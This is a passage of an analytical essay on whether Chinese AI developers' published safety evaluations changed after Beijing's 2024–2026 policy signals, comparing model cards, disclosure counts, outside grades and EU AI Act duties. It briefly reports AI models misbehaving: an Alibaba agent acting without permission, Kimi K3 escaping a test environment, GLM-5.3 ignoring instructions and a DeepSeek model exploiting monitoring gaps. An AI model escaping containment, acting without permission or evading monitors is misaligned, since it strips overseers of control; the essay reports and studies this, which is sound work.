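| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 5, cyberattacks only | Xi's Shanghai speech |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 24 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4, cyberattacks only | Framework 3.0 |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 3, possibly higher | Framework 3.0 |

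The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the ratings for V4 and Qwen3.5 Max firmer than the developers' own histories would allow. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, looked for dangerous-capability evaluations of both models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research, scheming, and manipulation, and recorded "Not Mentioned" in all five areas.

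### Which families rose, and in which risk area

Disclosure fell after the early signals. Three of the four releases before Framework 1.0 came with at least some content-safety scores. Only two of the nine releases with a firm or probable rating between Framework 1.0 and the end of July 2026, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, came with any safety results.

Zhipu was the first to expand its safety documentation, in August 2026, followed by Moonshot in October and Alibaba in November. All three wrote about cyberattacks, and Alibaba also named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. None of the three is known to have discussed loss of control in its launch materials, a risk that Xi and the CAC had both raised that summer. DeepSeek has changed its company-wide policy but, as far as is known, has not yet changed the documents for any model.

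Sixteen releases in the table have a firm or probable rating, and three of these reached level 3. Fisher's exact test can be applied to all sixteen with different dividing dates. One date in the table, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, has nothing to do with Beijing.

| Dividing date | Level 3 or higher before | Level 3 or higher after | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 0.53 |
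| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 0.04 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0 of 11 | 3 of 5 | 0.02 |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | 0 of 13 | 3 of 3 | 0.002 |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 0.03 |

Four of the five p-values are below the customary 0.05, but the same three releases produce all of them, and almost any dividing date in the year before August 2026 would give similar results. The releases are also not independent, since Alibaba described nearly the same data filtering that Moonshot had announced three weeks earlier. The unrated releases could change the result too, particularly if Qwen3.8-Max or one of the Kimi models between K2 and K3 reached level 3. The figures are decent evidence that something changed in the second half of 2026, but they give almost no indication of what caused it, because an American company's product launch fits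 them about as well as Framework 3.0 does.

### The SemiAnalysis count

Four developers are a small sample. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a wider count, covering 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review, the companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

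Of 857 releases, SemiAnalysis found 31 (3.6%) with a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Nine of those 31 (1.1% of all releases) had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The developers of the remaining 13 disclosed something else about safety, perhaps a description of safety training without scores.

A Russian summary, SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), gives more detail on timing. Sixteen of the 31 results came out after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Nine were on time, and the timing of the other six is unexplained. Nearly two-thirds of the 25 results with known timing were therefore late. A business that adopted one of those models in its first month would usually have done so without the safety results.

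SemiAnalysis counted any published figures on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities as a result, so a content test alone was enough. SecurityLab reports that only three documents covered capabilities for cyberattacks or biological harm, and that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. If each document covered one release, about 0.35% of releases would have a published test of those capabilities.

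### What the 857 includes

The denominator averages about 95 releases per company, far more than the number of flagships. Neither summary explains exactly what SemiAnalysis treated as a separate release, but a count that high must include many smaller and specialised models. Developers commonly publish a model in several sizes, with separate versions for chat or coding. Qwen3Guard, for example, came in three sizes and two versions, which could count as six releases.

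A company that publishes a thorough safety evaluation of its flagship and then releases nine smaller variants without one has a disclosure rate of 10%, even though it has covered its most capable model. Requiring each evaluation to match a specific model can also lower the rate. Alibaba's safety table for Qwen2 gave results for the 72-billion-parameter version, so the smaller Qwen2 models would presumably count as having no evaluation.

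The share is much higher when only flagships are counted. Fourteen of the releases with a firm or probable rating in the first table came out before SemiAnalysis's cut-off, and six of them (43%) had some safety result in their launch documents. If all the flagships without a firm rating had none, the share would still be about a quarter, many times higher than 1.1%. Even so, the figure is hardly reassuring, since four of the six releases were at level 1.

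The smaller variants still matter, because they are cheaper to run and so reach more people, and GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, has no known cyber results of its own. But a missing biological weapons test matters little for a speech model or a tiny translation model. A count weighted by capability or downloads would be more informative than 1.1% or 43%.

### Why the count cannot show a change

The totals cover almost six years, and neither summary breaks them down by year or company, so they cannot show whether disclosure rose after any of Beijing's signals. For example, suppose that 400 of the releases came before Framework 1.0 and 457 after it. The published total of 31 results, or 3.6%, would be the same whether the rate rose from 1.0% (4 results) to 5.9% (27 results) or fell from 4.5% (18 results) to 2.8% (13 results).

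Reasoning models were somewhat better documented than the rest of the sample, although SecurityLab calls them the most noticeable gap. 93% of them had no published results, compared with about 96% of the whole sample. Since they arrived mostly after Framework 1.0, this might be indirect evidence that disclosure improved over time. It might equally mean that reasoning models are more often flagships, which tend to get a full technical report anyway. I would not put much weight on it either way.

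The count also ended one day after Framework 3.0 appeared, so it doesn't measure how developers responded to that version. It includes GLM-5.3 but not K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max or DeepSeek's policy, and so leaves out two of the three launches that reached level 3.

### Outside grades before and after

The Future of Life Institute's index is better suited to measuring change because the institute repeats it with mostly the same indicators. A panel of experts grades each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averages the results on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, used evidence up to 8 November, less than eight weeks after Framework 2.0. The summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, and neither edition includes Moonshot.

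| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 1.12 | 0.88 | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D | F |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
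| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D- |

All three Chinese companies' scores fell, by an average of 0.30, while the five American companies' average fell by 0.08. Subtracting the American change from the Chinese one, as in a natural experiment, gives −0.22. If Framework 2.0 or Xi's remark in January had led Chinese developers to document frontier risks better, the difference should have been positive.

The size of that difference is not very reliable. The panel shrank from eight members to seven between editions, with two leaving and one joining, and each member decides how to weight the indicators. The institute also added two indicators on current harms. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from B to C+ on risk assessment, which suggests that the panel had become stricter. The American companies are also a poor comparison group, since most of them sell closed models and are subject to different laws.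 Still, these figures show no clear improvement.

The six indicators behind the risk assessment grade are closer to the subject of release documents than the overall score:

- dangerous-capability evaluations
- elicitation, meaning the methods used to bring out a model's full abilities in those evaluations
- human uplift trials, which measure whether a model helps people do harm
- independent review of safety evaluations
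- external testing before release
- bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws

On the first of these, GLM-5 did slightly better than V4 and Qwen3.5 Max because it had a CyberGym score, 43.2%, although the Future of Life Institute agrees that this was not part of a risk assessment. The institute also records that Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, without giving details of them. So Zhipu apparently ran some kind of evaluation but published nothing about it.

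Mistral, which does not answer to a Chinese regulator, entered the index only in summer 2026, so its score of 0.33, the lowest of all nine companies, cannot be compared with an earlier one. Its entries for dangerous-capability evaluations were all "Not Mentioned", as were those of V4 and Qwen3.5 Max. The near-absence of such evaluations from Chinese documents in early 2026 was therefore not unique to China.

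In the summer edition, the panel credited Alibaba with more transparent disclosure of "misalignment propensity" than its peers, which seems to contradict the blank entries. The praise comes under current harms, where the panel also says the company properly handled an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission. The praise may refer to that incident or to something else outside the launch documents.

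In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Six months later, Zhipu still had no published safety framework, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba. The panel described leaving the problem to government guidance as "complete passivity".

Evidence collection for the index ended before any of the three launches that reached level 3, so the next edition will be the first that could reflect them. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is less useful for this question because the editions that the Future of Life Institute cites, from October 2023 and May 2024, both predate Framework 1.0. They could provide a baseline but not a before-and-after comparison.

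### Tests whose results stay anonymous

Test results might also appear outside developers' own documents. CAICT, the government think tank that announced the companies' safety pledge in 2024, has tested Chinese models for years. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The remaining two presumably did worse, since CAICT's tests had found high risks in Chinese models, according to the newsletter.

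CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. Only four models did better than medium risk, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been at medium risk or worse. We can't draw a similar conclusion about Zhipu or DeepSeek, because all four GLM models, or both DeepSeek models, could have been among the best four. A customer choosing between the three companies would learn almost nothing from this. CAICT and possibly the companies know which model is which, so the tests may well influence how developers train their models without this showing in a model card.

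CAICT's regular benchmark is no more open. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT did not publicly attribute scores to companies, although its benchmark was the only one of three Chinese safety benchmarks with frequent updates. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in the text a model reads.

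The scope of the benchmark had also narrowed. CAICT's first edition, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are about as close to loss of control as a question-and-answer test is likely to get. That was five months before TC260 published Framework 1.0. Later updates concentrated on fewer subjects, and CAICT's published results covered less about these risks just as official statements were beginning to cover more.

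In 2026 CAICT launched a new round of evaluations and worked through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities also began building a benchmark for AI models that July. The concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations, so more state testing does not necessarily mean more testing for frontier risk.

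### More testing than publication

Companies send the regulator extensive documentation that the public does not see. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the filing that the CAC requires, which includes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. There have been more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek. These documents mostly concern content security, but they are another reason not to treat an empty model card as proof that a company did no testing.

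*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the lack of documented testing for V3.2 that Chinese companies are not testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The press report of DeepSeek's private evaluation in 2025 is weak evidence against this.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the official Framework 2.0 calls on developers to test regularly for technical loss-of-control risks. The institute also describes a draft Shanghai standard that lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the potential high-risk capabilities of large models, but requires evaluation only of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The draft calls for a detailed evaluation report. The institute does not mention a duty to publish the results in either case.

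Independent groups have published more research on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI, which assessed V4 Pro for DeepSeek, also monitors this research in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, an increase of nearly 60%. Most of the research groups are at universities, so the increase may not reflect any change by the model developers, and two monthly figures are weak evidence of a trend.

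Tests of named models are more directly comparable with what developers publish. In October 2026, AsiaOne reported that a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring and would follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. CAISI had reported on GLM-5.2 in July. For both models, information about severe risks was available only from outside evaluators.

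Testing therefore seems to have grown faster than developers' own disclosures, at least until August 2026. The evidence is uneven, since nobody has counted the tests as SemiAnalysis counted the disclosures, and much of the state's testing concerns ordinary reliability. But this pattern fits the authorities' request for testing and reporting to officials.

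## What else could have moved the documents

Beijing's signals are only one possible reason why Chinese developers began to write about frontier risk in the second half of 2026. Their models had become better at hacking, the EU had started to enforce its AI law, and Chinese authorities already had binding rules on ethics review and content. Some models had also misbehaved in tests, and journal referees had asked DeepSeek for safety results. The timing and wording of the documents, the risks they cover and the order in which companies changed should differ depending on the cause.

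| Possible cause | When documents should change | Expected wording | Expected risk area | Who should move first | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official signals | Within months of a signal, at several firms | The Framework's categories | Loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks | Firms that help draft standards | Timing fits from July 2026; little else does |
| Growing capability | When a model's dangerous skills jump | Test names and scores | Cyberattacks | Firms nearest the frontier | Good for Zhipu and Moonshot, poor for DeepSeek |
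| Foreign law | Around August 2025 or August 2026 | European terms | The EU's four specified risks | Firms that offer models in Europe | Very good for DeepSeek's wording, poor for the others |
| Binding Chinese rules | When a rule takes effect | Legal terms | Mostly content security | All firms together | Good for early content tests and DeepSeek's committee |
| Incidents in 2026 | Soon after an incident | An account of the incident | Loss of control | The firm involved | Weak |
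| Journal referees | During peer review | Whatever the referees requested | Any | A firm that submits a paper | Good, but only for R1 |

### Official signals

GLM-5.3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max all came out within four months of Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech in July 2026, as we would expect if Beijing's signals prompted the changes in documentation. The first two versions of the Framework had no comparable effect. V3.2, the first flagship with a firm rating after Framework 2.0, was released without any safety results.

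The documents' wording gives less support to the idea that Beijing influenced them. TC260's vocabulary is easy to recognise. For example, TC260 groups missiles with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and classifies wider effects on society as "derivative" risks. Neither usage is known to appear in the four developers' launch documents or in DeepSeek's policy. Alibaba's safety training for Qwen4-Max covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is the usual Western list.

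The risk area and the order in which the companies acted also don't fit well with the idea that Beijing's signals prompted the changes. Xi and the CAC stressed loss of control, but the three launches dealt mainly with cyberattacks. Alibaba had contributed to Framework 2.0 and was in the best position to know what TC260 wanted, yet it changed its documents after Zhipu and Moonshot did.

### Growing capability

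Zhipu attributed the GLM-5.3 delay to the model's test results, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's hacking scores with and without data filtering. Both companies wrote about benchmarks rather than policy and addressed cyberattacks first, as we would expect if the capability explanation is correct.

Moonshot's silence about cyber risk when it launched K3 in July 2026 is much harder to explain this way. Zhipu had not discussed cyber risk when it launched GLM-5.2 in June either, but Moonshot had more reason to, because K3 completed 70 tasks in Zhipu's six-hour ExploitGym runs and GLM-5.2 completed only 39. GLM-5.3 then completed 130. Developers may start to worry somewhere between 70 and 130 tasks, but such a threshold is easy to find afterwards, and a single jump cannot test it.

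Companies may also have started with cyberattacks because cyber skills are easier to test and sell. An exploit either works or doesn't, public benchmarks already exist, and customers will pay for a model that finds software flaws. Testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen requires biologists and carefully chosen substitutes for dangerous experiments, and few customers would pay more for a high score. Companies might therefore publish cyber results first even if their models were equally dangerous in every area. This commercial explanation fits Zhipu's disclosures fairly well, but it fits Moonshot's badly because the company accepted a drop of almost ten points on its own benchmark when it filtered the data.

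The capability explanation is weakest for DeepSeek. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro was behind the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested, and was mainly concerned about the model's misuse in cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro could help users find and exploit vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself, and its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. If DeepSeek had based its policy on these results, it would probably have concentrated on cyberattacks and biology, but it gave manipulation and loss of control the same standing. This may be partly because the policy also covers future models, but the choice of four areas also has a close precedent in Europe.

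### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). For models that were already on the market, enforcement starts a year later (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

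The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty. Under the EU's guidance, reproduced on Zacherl's website *Code of Practice* (2025), this exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". It also does not cover Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba has not published the weights.

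Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common approximation gives the amount for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations of training compute, or a third of the threshold. The same calculation gives about 3.0 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 and 7.8 × 10^24 for the largest open Qwen2.5 model, both also below the threshold. Some of the developers' 2026 models may have reached it, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

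The basic duties have therefore applied since August 2025 to any new model that the four developers place on the EU market, though open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. The heavier duties apply only to models that cross the threshold or that the Commission designates. A company that expected its next model to cross the threshold would have had good reason to prepare in 2026.

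The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its part on severe risks, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. A company that signs it adopts a risk framework and sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model before release. The company also publishes summaries of the framework and reports if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. None of the four Chinese developers was among the first signatories in August 2025.

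The EU enforcement date fits the timing about as well as Xi's speech does. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 twelve days after that date, and DeepSeek published its policy 123 days after it. But little besides the date connects Zhipu's launch with EU law. The known launch text doesn't use the Code's distinctive terms. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Zhipu's evaluators had ten during its two-week delay.

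### DeepSeek's policy beside the EU's Code

CSET notes that companies following the Code must always assess four specified risks. The table compares these risks and some other features of the Code with DeepSeek's policy.

| | EU Code | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| General term | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, also called frontier risk |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
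| Hacking | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Influence | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Capabilities covered | "High-impact capabilities" | High-impact dual-use capabilities |
| Sources of risk | Capabilities, propensities, affordances, contextual factors | Capabilities, behavioural tendencies, available resources, deployment environment |
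| Buffer below unacceptable risk | Safety margin | Safety margin |
| Public version | Summary of the framework | Policy summary |

The four headings prove little, since many lists of frontier risks have similar ones, but the details are more revealing. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and DeepSeek's definition has the same three parts. The Code then names eight possible sources of the danger. DeepSeek's reported list matches the last six, from self-replication to building other AI systems, apparently in the same order.

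Other passages match too. Yicai's account of the policy says AI significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors, a phrase the Code uses for both weapons and cyberattacks. It also describes large-scale manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion and deception, which is close to the Code's definition. The phrase about high-impact capabilities reported by IT之家 resembles the AI Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek's top tier, L3, uses the same comparison. This many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

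However, DeepSeek's policy departs from the Code in several ways. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and according to ChinaTechNews it takes its red-line categories from the framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published. The Code requires a company's risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached, whereas DeepSeek's tiers depend on other companies' models. The Code also requires a forecast of when the company's models will reach higher tiers and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention neither.

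DeepSeek could have picked up the European terms in other ways, so their use does not prove that European law was the motive. METR, the American evaluation group, wrote a template for company policies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the Code's third draft. The template is in the public domain and available in simplified Chinese. METR (2025) later issued a revised version, which also uses the term "systemic risks". DeepSeek's policy team could have started from either version without seeking European legal advice.

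Concordia AI is another likely channel. It called its evaluation of V4 Pro a "Systemic Risk Assessment" a week before DeepSeek published its policy, and the five areas it tested match the policy's four if biology and chemistry are combined. In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how to qualify outside evaluators. The evaluator DeepSeek hired therefore already knew the European rules. DeepSeek might have been preparing to comply with them, or it might have wanted the most experienced Chinese specialists.

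The Code's drafters hoped for this kind of influence, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu that their chapter could be a starting point for global standards, though the models they gave as examples were all American. DeepSeek's policy is good evidence that European concepts reached China, whatever part the threat of enforcement played.

### Binding Chinese rules

China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations working in fields such as AI to set up a committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The measures explain the form of DeepSeek's committee well, but not its timing, because Yicai Global described it as newly established in December 2026, three years after the duty began. The industry ministry's August 2025 consultation on ethics measures specifically for AI may have been a more recent prompt.

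The 2023 measures can explain why DeepSeek gave release decisions to an ethics committee, but not what the committee does. They do not require a company to compare its model with the strongest open model, test it without service-side filters or publish its reasons for a release, so the substance of the policy came from elsewhere. The duty they impose could apply to all four developers, since all work on AI, yet only DeepSeek is known to have given such a committee authority over publishing weights.

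The rules on registering a chatbot encourage companies to focus their safety documentation on the content of its answers. A company generally has to send the CAC a safety assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. To pass under a February 2024 version of the content standard, at least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

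A company preparing for registration therefore needs a high score, a large bank of content questions and staff to judge the answers. Publishing some of these results takes little extra work, which may be why content tests dominate the early reports. A dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't count toward these pass marks, and it needs different skills because evaluators have to get the model to try as hard as it can, whereas the registration tests reward refusal.

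DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing content results in their flagship reports in 2024, though, which suggests that registration wasn't the main influence. If it had been, the results should have become a permanent part of release documents. The companies probably stopped because the CAC wants to see the results itself but doesn't require companies to show them to anyone else.

### Incidents and referees

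Incidents came too late to explain the first change. There is no known public incident involving a GLM model from before Zhipu's August launch, and Irregular's reports of GLM-5.3 ignoring instructions came afterwards. Moonshot limited the hacking skills of its next model after Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment. However, the company is not known to have given the escape as a reason, and it did not write about loss of control.

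Alibaba's response fits even less well. If Alibaba had been reacting mainly to Cohere's accusation about a Qwen model, it would have explained how it stops agents from contacting outside servers. Instead, it explained how it reduces attack skills and weapons risks.

Of all these causes, journal referees had the clearest effect but also the narrowest, since it did not extend beyond the *Nature* paper on R1. The referees wanted the results published and could withhold something DeepSeek wanted. TC260 is not known to have wanted the results published or to have had similar leverage.

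American evaluators may have had a similar but weaker influence on Zhipu. The company published cyber results for GLM-5.3 five weeks after CAISI pointed out the gaps in GLM-5.2's documentation. It still left out resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, so CAISI's criticism is at best a partial explanation.

### Mistral and Meta as comparisons

The French developer Mistral, which is closer to the EU's regulators than any of the four Chinese companies, signed the Code in 2025. But its documents contained no dangerous-capability evaluations when the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Since European law had not yet produced such disclosures from a European signatory, its lack of effect on Chinese developers until then is unsurprising.

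An open-weight developer can adopt a risk policy without encouragement from Beijing, as Meta did. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) includes version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, dated 14 July 2025, almost 17 months before DeepSeek's policy. The comparison shows no equivalent for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba.

Neither comparison covers the months after August 2026, when the Chinese documents changed. If Mistral expanded its documentation in the same months, European enforcement or growing capability would be a more likely cause. If it did not, a cause specific to China would be more likely.

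### When Beijing reacts to the same events

These causes may overlap with Beijing's concern, since Beijing also reacts to incidents, foreign rules and what models can do. The hacking ability of the best models reportedly changed policymakers' view of AI, and both TC260 and the CAC cited incidents from tests.

AI models' improved hacking skills may have alarmed officials and developers separately, so that their statements changed at about the same time without either group influencing the other. Or those skills may have alarmed officials, who then influenced the developers. The dates could be identical in both cases, but Beijing's signals would have affected the developers' documents only in the second.

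GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were strong at hacking and came out before Xi's speech, K3 by a single day. Neither launch included safety results. GLM-5.3 came out after the speech with much stronger hacking skills, and Zhipu discussed the danger openly. This is some evidence that capability alone was not enough to change the documentation and that the change in official tone contributed, but it is weak because the EU's enforcement date and CAISI's criticism of Zhipu also fell between the launches of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

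Chinese companies with weaker models heard the same speeches but had less to report. SemiAnalysis found only three documents on cyber or biological capabilities in its sample, which ran to mid-September 2026. If the speeches had been enough on their own, more of these companies should have written something, although two months is a short time to run new tests. DeepSeek also lagged behind the best models but still wrote a detailed policy, though its wording suggests European influence as much as Beijing's.

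There may also have been several causes, each sufficient on its own. For example, either its test results or official concern might have been enough to make Zhipu delay GLM-5.3. Zhipu would then have delayed the model even if one of them had been absent, so a search for the one necessary cause would find none. Such motives leave few public traces, so Beijing's influence could be real but impossible to separate from the other causes.

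### Slow and private influence

The opposite objection is that the tests above are too strict about timing. Chinese policy often works through expert committees, draft standards and private conversations, and companies may take a year or more to respond. A study that looked only for changes within a few months of a signal would miss such a slow response.

In one plausible example, state support for frontier-risk research could have influenced DeepSeek's policy through the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines, without the company responding directly to any speech. On this account, Beijing had its effect by tolerating and supporting a community of specialists, and that effect took more than two years to appear. But Concordia AI and the laboratory could probably have developed many of the same ideas from international research without any signals from Beijing.

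A longer window also makes accidental matches more likely. The authorities and state-backed bodies issued at least 18 signals between July 2024 and September 2026, with gaps of no more than about four months. Any document from this period would therefore appear within about four months of some signal, even if its writers had never heard of one. If the permitted delay is two years, every document after Framework 1.0 follows several signals from Beijing that could have caused it. Timing is then no longer evidence, and the case for a slow effect needs evidence of another kind.

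The expected signs of slow influence through standards bodies are mostly missing so far. Such influence should have reached Alibaba first, because it takes part in those bodies, and should have brought TC260's categories into company documents, but neither has happened. Later releases can still test this explanation. If developers start to report TC260's five risk grades on their model cards, the Framework will have had a delayed effect.

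Private pressure is even harder to test. Officials who receive vulnerability reports from Zhipu or registration files from DeepSeek could easily ask for more caution by telephone. Companies would then change their practices and give technical reasons in public, just as they would if the reasons really were technical. Zhipu's and Moonshot's stated reasons are therefore consistent with private requests but are not evidence of them.

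### Reasons to stay silent

All of these causes may lead a company to test more without publishing more. A developer may fear giving foreign regulators evidence against its models. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that by early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy had told staff not to use it. These restrictions were about data and national security, not biological weapons or loss of control. If DeepSeek had reported that its own model could help with cyberattacks, it would have given other governments another reason to act.

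Later events made this fear more reasonable. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* describes an American government evaluation that was unfavourable to DeepSeek's models. Chang and Hsiao describe in DIGITIMES domestic reasons for discretion, which also discourage disclosure. These reasons could hide an effect of Beijing's signals or even make it look like the opposite effect.

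Staying silent about a model's risks protects an open-weight developer less than a closed one, because foreign governments can download the model and test it themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But those tests cannot prove that the company knew about a danger before it published the weights. A developer's lawyers might worry more about such proof than about the test score.

European law lets companies disclose results to the regulator without publishing them all. Companies that follow the Code send their full reports to the AI Office, which has to protect confidential information, and they can remove sensitive details from the public summaries. Even effective EU enforcement might therefore add only a few pages to a model card, while the full results stay with the regulator, as they do in China.

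Fear of foreign regulators cannot explain every omission, since Zhipu also published nothing about GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, one of the model's strengths.
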